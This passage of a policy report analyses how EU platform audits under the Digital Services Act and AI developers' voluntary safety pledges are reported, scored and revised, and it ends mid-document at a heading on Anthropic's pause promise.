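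### Enforcement so far

It is not clear that any DSA decision has yet relied on the code. The better-known cases concern duties in the law itself. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches involving its blue checkmarks, its ad library and researchers' access to public data, none of which depended on X having left the code.

A recent case against Meta provides an example of binding commitments. Meta settled the case without a fine by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also promised to give users more ways to challenge its moderation decisions. *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (Euronews, 2026) describes these commitments as legally binding.

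Under Article 71 of the DSA, the Commission can make binding the commitments a company offers during a case. These have little in common with commitments under the disinformation code except the name. If Meta breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen the case, fine the company up to 6% of its turnover and impose daily penalties until it complies, without first proving the original breach. Meta also cannot drop such a commitment by sending a new list to a task-force, as it can under the code.

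Other cases are less advanced. EU DisinfoLab noted that the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed in November 2026. On 3 December the EU accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam ads, according to Digital Journal's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026). Scam ads are closer to consumer fraud than to the political and health falsehoods the code mainly addresses.

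It may be too early for the code to feature in a decision, since auditors could not begin checking its commitments until July 2025 and DSA cases often take years. The Commission is also short of staff to enforce the DSA, according to EU DisinfoLab. A case about disinformation would probably be harder than one about a reporting button, because the Commission can count the clicks needed to report a post but would have to say how much action against disinformation is enough to show that a platform does too little.

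National regulators cannot always get platforms to act. Before Spain's general election on 29 November 2026, fact-checkers warned about false claims of electoral fraud. These claims made up a quarter of the disinformation they debunked, and they found them in one in five of nearly 1,200 TikTok videos about the election. EU DisinfoLab reported that the Spanish regulator responsible for the DSA lacked the powers to press the platforms to act. The Commission had still not updated its election guidelines for platforms.

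## What the audits check and who controls them

The yearly audits under the DSA give an outside firm regular access to a platform's internal records, so it can compare published figures with the company's logs. Researchers who graded the platforms' reports on the disinformation code could point out missing answers but could not make that comparison. The platform, however, chooses the audit firm, pays it and can hire a different one the next year.

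### How an audit works

For its second audit, for example, Google hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to examine Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the audit covered the year to 31 May 2025, and EY finished in late August.

The auditor has to decide what counts as compliance with each duty. EY had 352 obligations to check across the five services. It failed Google on an obligation if the company's procedures for meeting it worked properly for less than 95% of the year, or if the error rate was above 5%. It could also fail Google for another serious fault that a percentage would not capture.

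Auditors gather evidence by interviewing staff, reading internal documents, trying out the service and inspecting samples. If a platform must promptly tell people what it decided about posts they reported, an auditor might check that the software for sending these messages works and that somebody monitors it. Or it might pull a few hundred cases from the records and see whether each person got an answer. The approach varies by obligation, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that some auditors did not consistently explain which one they had used.

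The auditor gives a separate opinion on each obligation. Google got a positive one, with or without comments, on 331 of its 352 obligations, or 94%. All five services still got a negative opinion overall, because the Commission's audit rules require one whenever a service fails a single obligation. One of Google Shopping's failures was a missing summary of its policy on product ratings. Google complains that this standard gives an inaccurate picture, and the overall opinion is indeed nearly useless. The individual opinions are more informative. The grading scale in Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) for its Play store distinguishes partial compliance from outright failure and marks the faults that Google had already fixed.

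Google had a month to respond to EY's recommendations, and replied that it had already fixed 18 of the 21 faults behind EY's negative opinions. It was less definite about some of the others. EY had found that 23 YouTube policies were missing in two of the EU's official languages, and recommended publishing them in those languages. Google answered that YouTube would assess the policies and act "to the extent necessary and appropriate". It is unclear what YouTube needed to assess, since the DSA requires very large platforms to publish their terms in the official languages of every EU country where they operate.

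### What auditors do with a vague promise

An auditor checking compliance with the disinformation code starts from the list of measures the company has accepted for each service. This list can be hard to establish when a company's report contradicts itself about what it accepted, as TikTok's does on measure 1.1. The auditor also needs a test for each measure, and the code lets the company propose its own benchmarks.

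Some measures are fairly easy to test. For example, an auditor can use a company's records to recount the ad removals the company reports under measure 2.3. If the company reports 10,000 removals and the records show 9,700, the error is about 3%, and the company would pass under EY's 5% threshold. If the records show 9,000, the error is about 11%, and the company would fail. No outside researcher could do this check. However, it would not show how many false ads the company had missed.

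Commitment 14, on fake accounts and other manipulation, is much harder to audit. In the text reproduced in YouTube's March 2026 report, signatories promise to "put in place or further bolster policies" against such behaviour. A company that has added one paragraph to its rules has arguably bolstered them. If the auditor demands more, the company can object that the auditor is rewriting a voluntary promise, so I suspect most auditors would accept the paragraph.

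Auditors have already faced this problem with the DSA itself. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares eight first-round audits of a rule that platforms must give influencers a way to mark paid posts as advertising that other users can clearly recognise. The law does not specify how prominent the label should be, or whether the tool must work on both the app and the website. The auditors found all eight platforms compliant, although only seven offered a labelling tool. X expected users to type hashtags such as #ad.

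The only step all eight audits shared was asking the company's staff how the system worked. Five auditors checked whether users could see the label, and two checked whether the company had translated it. Only LinkedIn's auditor, Deloitte, gave a sample size, which was one video. Some platforms supplied their own definitions, but these were not much use. Snapchat's audit defined "unambiguous" as "leaving no room for multiple interpretations", which does not help an auditor decide whether a particular label passes. Annabell's earlier research had found the tools on several of these platforms hard to reach or see.

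X's auditor recommended a proper label. X declined, arguing partly that the auditor had already found it compliant. A lenient audit opinion can therefore give a platform a reason to reject the auditor's own recommendation.

Regulators could set the missing standards, but so far they mostly haven't. *From first to second iteration* (2026), a civil society review of the platforms' risk reports, notes that the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services expressly declined to offer compliance guidance in their first joint report on systemic risks.

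The disinformation code has one advantage here because its template already has fields for specific answers and figures. But an auditor could confirm that a company had filled in every field without testing whether any of its measures worked.

### The first two rounds

The platforms published their first audits in late 2024 and their second in late 2025. KPMG counted the opinions on individual obligations:

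| Opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG audits platforms under the DSA, including AliExpress in the first round, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. Anyone can check its count against the published audits, but its description of the trend as "steady improvement" deserves more caution.

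Some of the improvement is real. In the second audit, EY confirmed that Google had fixed nine faults from the first. Across all the platforms, negative audit opinions on manipulative design, such as interfaces that push users into unintended choices, fell from about 26% to 5%. Auditors also found discrepancies between some platforms' internal data and the figures in their public transparency reports. Outsiders could not have established this from the disinformation reports, which is the best argument for having audits.

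The count is also seriously flawed as a measure of progress because the percentages in the table exclude cases in which an auditor reached no conclusion. In an invented example, a platform fails 11 of 100 obligations one year. The next year, its auditor declines to judge five of those 11, and nothing else changes. The platform's failure rate falls from 11% to about 6% (six of 95) without any improvement in its conduct. KPMG does not report how much of the actual fall came about this way, but auditors withheld many conclusions in 2025, most often for Facebook, Instagram and the shopping site Zalando.

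The two rounds also covered different platforms, with 19 audits in the first and 23 in the second. The results depend on how auditors grouped obligations, too. Wikipedia went from having no negative opinions to having the largest share of any platform. But its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation under the article, so one negative opinion could count several times.

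Some results got worse, which the average doesn't show. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. The share of audit opinions on this duty that were negative rose from 15% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

A platform can pass an audit by having good procedures on paper. KPMG found no negative audit opinions in 2025 on giving researchers access to data. The route by which vetted researchers can request internal data did not open until after the audit period, so auditors marked the duties under it as not applicable for about half of the platforms. The others still received opinions, based on evidence such as internal policies and plans for handling requests, although no researcher had yet made a request. Commitment 27 of the disinformation code had a similar weakness.

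Auditors treated systemic risk in much the same way. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 first-round audits and found that most auditors checked only procedures. They looked at whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. The DSA also requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when to do one. None of them concluded that a particular launch should have triggered an assessment, which would have required deciding what "critical" means.

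The civil society review found the same gap in the platforms' own risk reports for 2025. The platforms listed many measures to protect elections and public debate but gave no baselines, no measurable outcomes and no account of what would have happened without the measures. The reviewers rated Meta "very weak" and Google and LinkedIn "weak" on whether an outsider could assess how well their measures worked. The reviewers wanted platforms to examine how their own algorithms harm debate. Someone who thinks bad actors are the main problem might judge the reports less harshly, but the baselines would still be missing.

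The newest reports have the same problem. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated content on the platform.

### X replaces its auditor

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, was the only firm in the first round to give negative opinions on systemic risk. The Commission had been investigating X on the same subject since December 2023, but FTI reached its conclusions independently.

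FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks, although the law lists all of these as factors to consider. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not produce it. FTI also could not verify that X had kept the supporting documents for its risk assessment, so it gave no conclusion on that duty.

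FTI also faulted X's assessment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X presented the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought leaving the posts up might also create risk, and expected X to assess both effects.

These criticisms are mostly about X's procedures, but they were specific enough for X to act on. FTI did not measure how much harm the platform caused. X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. Because X gave reasons, its refusal was not necessarily illegal, but the possibility of a different ruling later was a weak reason not to produce a missing document.

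For the second round, X hired BDO, another accounting firm. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating X. According to KPMG, BDO's other opinions on individual obligations were all positive or positive with comments. The negative opinions X had received on systemic risk were gone, although no auditor had found that X had fixed the faults.

BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram were also under several investigations, and for that reason they got no overall opinion. The difference may only be in how the auditors handled uncertainty, but readers who compare the overall results would conclude that X had done worse than Facebook.

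### Why auditors withhold conclusions

BDO was following a policy that much of the industry shares. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. The group advises its members, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform over it. They issue a disclaimer of opinion instead. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on systemic risk.

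The association's reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen, which could change the auditor's conclusion. Albert suspects the firms are also worried about liability. If an auditor passes a platform that the Commission later finds broke the law, the auditor could face a legal challenge.

The concern about unseen evidence is reasonable, but it does not justify withholding an opinion. An auditor could give an opinion on the evidence it has and state clearly that the Commission may know more. FTI reached conclusions in this situation. The Commission makes its own legal findings, so a disagreement with an auditor would embarrass the firm but would not bind anyone. Albert also cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who argues that the legal basis for these disclaimers is doubtful. As of late 2025, the Commission had not taken a formal position.

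The disclaimers do the most damage on the platforms that most need checking, and they can last for years. The European Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam ads, and that this risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Meta can still contest these findings. But auditors are supposed to look for weak risk assessments, and Meta's auditor had given no opinion on Meta's in 2024.

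A platform under investigation may even benefit from a disclaimer, because it avoids a negative audit while the case continues. If auditors also wait for the courts to hear any appeals, as Albert fears, the platform could go unaudited for most of a decade.

### How much influence the platforms have

Three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Of the 19 platforms that had published two rounds of audits by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Keeping the same firm saves the time a new one would need to learn how a complicated service works, but it also means the auditor could lose a long-term client if its findings displease the platform.

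X's case suggests that a critical auditor can lose the work, but it is only one case, and X's motives are not public. Some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. Unlike X, the pornography site Pornhub kept FTI for its next audit after FTI found it non-compliant on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI then failed it on the same point, rejecting its argument that checking every user's age would drive people to less safe sites.

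The large firms do sometimes fail their clients on rules with clear answers. EY failed Google over untranslated policies and a single missing summary. The same firms were much more cautious about systemic risk, where a negative opinion would depend on the auditor's own judgement and the client could easily dispute it.

Platforms probably influence audits more through the definitions they supply than through the threat of dismissing the auditors. YouTube's first audit, in Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2024), includes a statement that Google's managers are solely responsible for the processes and controls behind the service's compliance. This is common in accounting, where managers describe how they run the business and auditors check the description. But accountants have had a long time to agree on how to measure revenue, while there is no agreement on what counts as adequate action against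 disinformation, so the company's own definition may be the only one the auditor has.

### The first audits of the disinformation code

The third round of audits began to appear in late November 2026 and should be the first to cover the disinformation code. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicted that every very large platform that has signed the code would have its first audit under it this year. On 1 December, Scott and Jahangir wrote that companies had not yet published all their documents for the round. It is not yet clear how Meta, Google, TikTok and Microsoft did on individual commitments.

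The best guide to what the audits may contain is the separate code on hate speech, which came under the DSA in January 2025. Auditors first covered it in the 2025 round, and KPMG collected the results:

| Service | Opinion on the hate speech code, 2025 |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Negative |
| LinkedIn | Positive with comments |
| Snapchat | Positive with comments |
| Facebook | None, because of open investigations |
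| Instagram | None, because of open investigations |
| X | None, although the audit mentions the code |
| TikTok | Not yet included |

Only three of the seven services got an audit opinion. They passed wherever the auditor gave an opinion on suitable terms and conditions, cooperation with other organisations or raising awareness. The problems were in commitment 2, on reviewing and removing illegal hate speech, the commitment that matters most to users.

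For LinkedIn and YouTube, the auditors linked their opinions on commitment 2 to their findings on the DSA's own rules for handling reports of illegal content. This is a sensible way to test a loose promise against firmer rules. It will be harder with the disinformation code because the DSA has no detailed rules on, for example, paying fact-checkers or labelling false but legal posts, so auditors will have to rely on the code's wording and the company's benchmarks.

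Auditors could also issue disclaimers on the disinformation code. Facebook and Instagram have accepted more measures than any other service, and their auditor has already withheld opinions on one code because of open investigations. The Commission also opened a case in December 2024 over TikTok's handling of election risks. If auditors withhold opinions for the same reason again, they may give full opinions on LinkedIn and Bing, which have dropped more than half of their measures, but few on the social networks where Science Feedback found the most disinformation.

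Advertising may be another gap. Google's advertising business has its own list of accepted measures, but it was not among the five services EY audited in 2025. The company that runs a very large platform is responsible for having the audit done, so an auditor could reasonably include the advertising measures. If the auditor leaves them out, nobody will have checked many of Google's promises to keep advertising money away from disinformation.

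## How AI developers have reported on their pledges

Neither the White House pledges nor the Seoul pledges came with a reporting template. AI developers describe their safety work in system cards, blog posts and policy documents, and readers have to work out which document relates to which pledge. ERGA had roughly the same problem when it read the platforms' free-form reports in 2019.

### Scoring the White House commitments

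Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Because the White House text does not define what counts as keeping a commitment, they split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: storing the weights securely, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to people whose jobs require it.

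A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363, or 76%. Random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, since the companies earned about half the available points. The whole team then discussed and settled the other 117. It published a reason for every score, so anyone can dispute one.

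The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). One indicator is worth 3.3 points, so OpenAI beat Anthropic by one. The top six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on safety practices. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

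| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because their models make no sound or images |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
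| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every kind of risk the text names |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

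The study also gives a second set of figures for model weights, with an average of 23% and ten scores of zero. The two sets differ only in Palantir's score. The detailed results give Palantir full marks by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. If it gets zero instead, the average falls to 17%.

Default points affect other scores too. Salesforce got 15 of 30 points, but four of those were for watermarking sound and images, which its main models don't produce. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 50% to 42%. When Mündges and Park averaged the platforms' scores, they left out measures that didn't apply, which seems fairer.

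### Silence and inaction

A company that protects its model weights can still score zero if it doesn't disclose how, and companies have good reason to say little about this. But Anthropic's safety framework mentions a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI has described the system that controls access to its weights. Other companies could probably disclose as much without helping anyone steal a model.

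Some companies that scored zero had published something, but too little. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and got no point because it did not show that they had covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Amazon described several kinds of red-teaming but not the results. In other cases the scoring looks harsh. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education. OpenAI still got no point for helping citizens understand the technology, because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limits and impact.

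Wang and colleagues also scored generously sometimes, giving credit for a constructive step even when something else the company did worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its services prevents the detection of child abuse material.

The platform studies have the same basic limit, but their low scores mean something different because the platforms had agreed to answer every question in the template. Leaving an answer blank therefore broke a promise, while most of the White House commitments have no such reporting requirement.

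The exception is the sixth commitment, on public reports, which a company can break by publishing nothing. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations for their main model. But a company that signed in July 2023 could argue that it owed no report, because the version it signed covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

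### The Hiroshima reports

AI developers have one common questionnaire for reporting on their pledges. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including testing for risks and reporting publicly on them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched the questionnaire in February 2025 as a framework for reporting on the code.

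The first version of the OECD's questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, transparency about AI systems, internal governance, labelling AI-made content, safety research, and benefits to society. It had no counterpart to the disinformation code's service level indicators. The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before it publishes them, and it makes the reporting organisations solely responsible for their accuracy.

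The first round of the HAIP reporting framework produced 25 reports. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and a preparatory school in South Korea. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues reviewed 24 of the reports and surveyed people who work on AI. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework had submitted a report.

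The questions were open enough for both a school and OpenAI to answer, but this also made the answers hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest, while Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at ten pages, shorter than the school's. A short report can still be good, but about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, and some gave a link in place of an answer. The linked pages may later change.

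Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by saying yes and describing a policy. Most companies said they had policies on privacy but gave little detail on, for example, how they remove personal information from training data. Companies described red-teaming programmes without giving error rates or test results. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. Bogen and colleagues noticed that developers under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail than smaller ones, because they can direct readers to material they have already polished.

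The reports had some value inside the companies. In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants said that writing one had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. The same participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. That could happen if readers marked a company down for admitting a weakness, but a ranking that rewarded specific answers, as the grading of the platforms' reports did, would hurt vague companies more than honest ones.

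Version 2.0 came out in May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it has a simpler structure, separate questions for model developers and for companies that use other people's models, and new material on AI agents. By the end of November, the OECD had published 35 reports for the second round, including ones from Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Mistral had pledged in May to complete a report, but neither company's had been published. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so these may just be late. Meta and xAI have not reported in either round.

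Companies can also choose which risks to discuss. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 large listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes developers that were not publicly traded in late 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which often write about misalignment. The study also counts mentions without assessing the quality of a company's work. Still, Saeri and colleagues sensibly propose asking each company which risks it faces and which safeguards address each one. A company could then no longer report only safeguards against the risks it finds easiest to discuss.

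### The accord on AI and elections

Platforms and AI developers signed a joint accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 against deceptive AI-generated content in that year's elections. Twenty companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 27. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI as well as Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. They pledged "reasonable precautions", according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The accord covered fake audio, video and images of candidates and officials, and false information about how to vote.

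The 2024 AI Elections Accord had eight commitments, including detecting deceptive AI election content, responding to it, educating the public and being open about company policies. It set no format or measures for reporting. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were by then filling in the disinformation code's reporting template every six months, so they were already familiar with more demanding requirements.

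The accord's signatories had three chances to describe their progress in 2024. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May, the accord's website published updates in September, and the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, asked them in December. The Brennan Center published the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded all three times. Across the three rounds, companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments on average.

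A senator's letter got far more replies than the companies' own website did. The letter may have been more effective because ignoring a senator can be embarrassing. But it also came first, so some companies may have felt they had already answered.

The Brennan Center rated each answer as meeting, partly meeting or not meeting the commitment, and assumed that the companies' answers were true. Even so, many answers were too vague for the top rating. X wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to attempts at manipulation but did not explain what those teams did. Stability AI cited its membership in the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group, but did not say what it had contributed.

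The ratings depended heavily on how much a company wrote. In its update for the accord's website, Google mentioned only general support for media literacy and got a partial rating for educating the public. In its letter to Warner, it described information panels and €25 million for media literacy programmes, and got the top rating for the same commitment. In the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which explains the rating method, about two-thirds of the "not met" ratings come from companies that sent no report. These ratings are good evidence that companies did not report on their promises, but little evidence of whether they kept them.

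### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul pledge is the easiest of these promises to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when they signed. The South Korean company Naver and the American start-up Magic followed later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the first half of February 2025.

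xAI published only a draft in February. The draft covered future models that were not yet in development, and xAI said that it would produce a revised version within three months. The final framework appeared in August. METR also lists a framework from Nvidia, which brings the total to 12 of the 20 signatories.

The eight signatories without a published framework are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax. All eight had missed the deadline by at least nine months when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviewed the record. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026. Some of the eight may consider a framework unnecessary because their models are well behind the most capable ones, but they still pledged to publish one. A company in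 that position could write a one-page framework explaining why its models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold.

### Models released without a system card

In 2025 three leading developers released models without a system card to show what their safety tests had found.

- **Google** opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card once the model was generally available.
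- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told TechCrunch that there would be no separate system card because the model was not a frontier model.
- **xAI** released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in late August. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI on safety, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public could not see the results.

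OpenAI's argument is the strongest of these. GPT-4.1 was less capable in several respects than models OpenAI had already released, and the White House text requires reports only on significant new models within its scope. Google's argument is weaker, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models in the world and anyone could use it. A model's risks do not depend on whether its developer calls the release experimental. If xAI had finished its tests before the release, as Hendrycks indicated, it is hard to see why xAI took six weeks to publish the results.

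This shows that developers decide when they owe the public a report, because they decide which models count as significant and when a model counts as released. The companies may still have run their tests.

### What the scorecards measure

Several organisations now grade AI developers regularly or have graded their safety frameworks. Their results look inconsistent because they grade different things.

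The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. These averages exaggerate the decline, because the 2025 index used different criteria and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The new criteria may explain part of that drop, but it is too large to dismiss. Developers that let anyone download their models scored better on average than those that don't, but Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which do, were all in the bottom half, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

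Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the text of the 12 safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 54%. Many of the commitments were so vague that they thought it would be hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

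The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, comes closest to judging companies' conduct. Seven experts used public evidence and a survey of the companies to grade nine of them on 37 indicators, covering topics including governance, harms from current models and plans for controlling much more capable AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the overall grades.

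| Scorecard | What it grades | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83% |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | How much developers disclose about their models | Average 40 out of 100 |
| Stelling and colleagues | The content of published safety frameworks | Median 18%; Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8% |
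| Future of Life Institute | Experts' judgement of safety practices | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

Anthropic received 80% on the White House pledges, 34% for its framework and a C+ for its practices. These results are compatible because the company published evidence for most of what it had promised, wrote a framework that was better than its rivals' but far below the standards of a mature industry, and did not persuade the experts that its safety work was good enough.

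The Future of Life Institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and some of its reviewers have publicly warned that the technology could cause human extinction. These views may have made its grades harsher, especially for plans to control very capable AI, where it gave no company more than a D+. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, so outsiders cannot recompute the grades the way they can recount Wang and colleagues' 30 points. The White House study and the transparency index share a researcher, Rishi Bommasani, and a similar method, so their findings that companies disclose too little are not fully independent.

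### Which failures are new

Most of the gaps in the AI companies' reporting resemble those in the platforms' reports:

| Kind of failure | Platforms | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Twitter left many sections of its 2023 report blank | Eight Seoul signatories published no safety framework |
| A policy in place of results | TikTok cited "enforcement measures" without details | Hiroshima reports described red-teaming but rarely what it found |
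| An answer on another subject | Instagram presented its privacy settings as media literacy | Meta presented public model documents as sharing information with other companies and governments |
| Membership in place of action | Companies reported attending task-force meetings | Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group |
| A claim that the promise does not apply | Microsoft said this of LinkedIn and deepfakes | OpenAI said this of GPT-4.1 and system cards |

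Implausible figures, such as TikTok's tiny share of fake accounts, are harder to find in the AI companies' general reports, mainly because those reports contain few figures. System cards contain many test results, but each developer chooses its own tests, so the results can be as hard to compare as the platforms' figures were in 2019.

Late reports do more damage in AI than they do for platforms. A platform's report covers the previous six months, so a three-week delay makes little difference. A system card should help people judge whether a model is safe enough to use, but Google and xAI published theirs after the public had been using the models for weeks.

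AI developers can also justify withholding information better than platforms can. A developer can reasonably claim that it would be dangerous to publish the defences around its model weights or the details of a test for biological weapons, while a platform can hardly claim that about its number of fact-checkers in Latvia. The public then can't tell justified secrecy from neglect, and a better questionnaire would not help, because an honest answer may be unsafe to publish.

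The last new gap concerns unreleased models. The disinformation code covers services that people already use, but an AI developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The White House promise of public reports applies only to models a company releases, so a developer could keep the promise while publishing nothing about its most capable model if it hasn't released that model. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

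## How AI pledges are revised and turned into law

A platform that wants to drop a measure from the disinformation code must first discuss the change with a task force that the Commission chairs, but an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework without asking anyone outside the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all done so, weakening some promises, strengthening others, and making a few depend on what their rivals do.

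### OpenAI's limit on risky releases

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but the company replaced it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to release a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

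The two rules are more similar than they sound, because a dangerous model with excellent safeguards might have passed under either. The old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while "High" describes what a model could do without them. But OpenAI no longer names a level of remaining risk that it will not exceed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new text, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

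OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It said the framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet that threshold. It planned to rely instead on its rules against political campaigning and on monitoring for misuse.

OpenAI strengthened one part of the framework. It now requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before its staff make large-scale use of a model rated High for hacking ability. The same critique described this as much better than the old framework, which had barely mentioned the problem.

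OpenAI also promises to halt development of any model that reaches its highest level, "Critical", until it has worked out adequate safeguards. But it expects to update the framework before any of its models reaches that level. The update might add the missing safeguards or weaken the promise to halt development, and nobody outside OpenAI has a say in which.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

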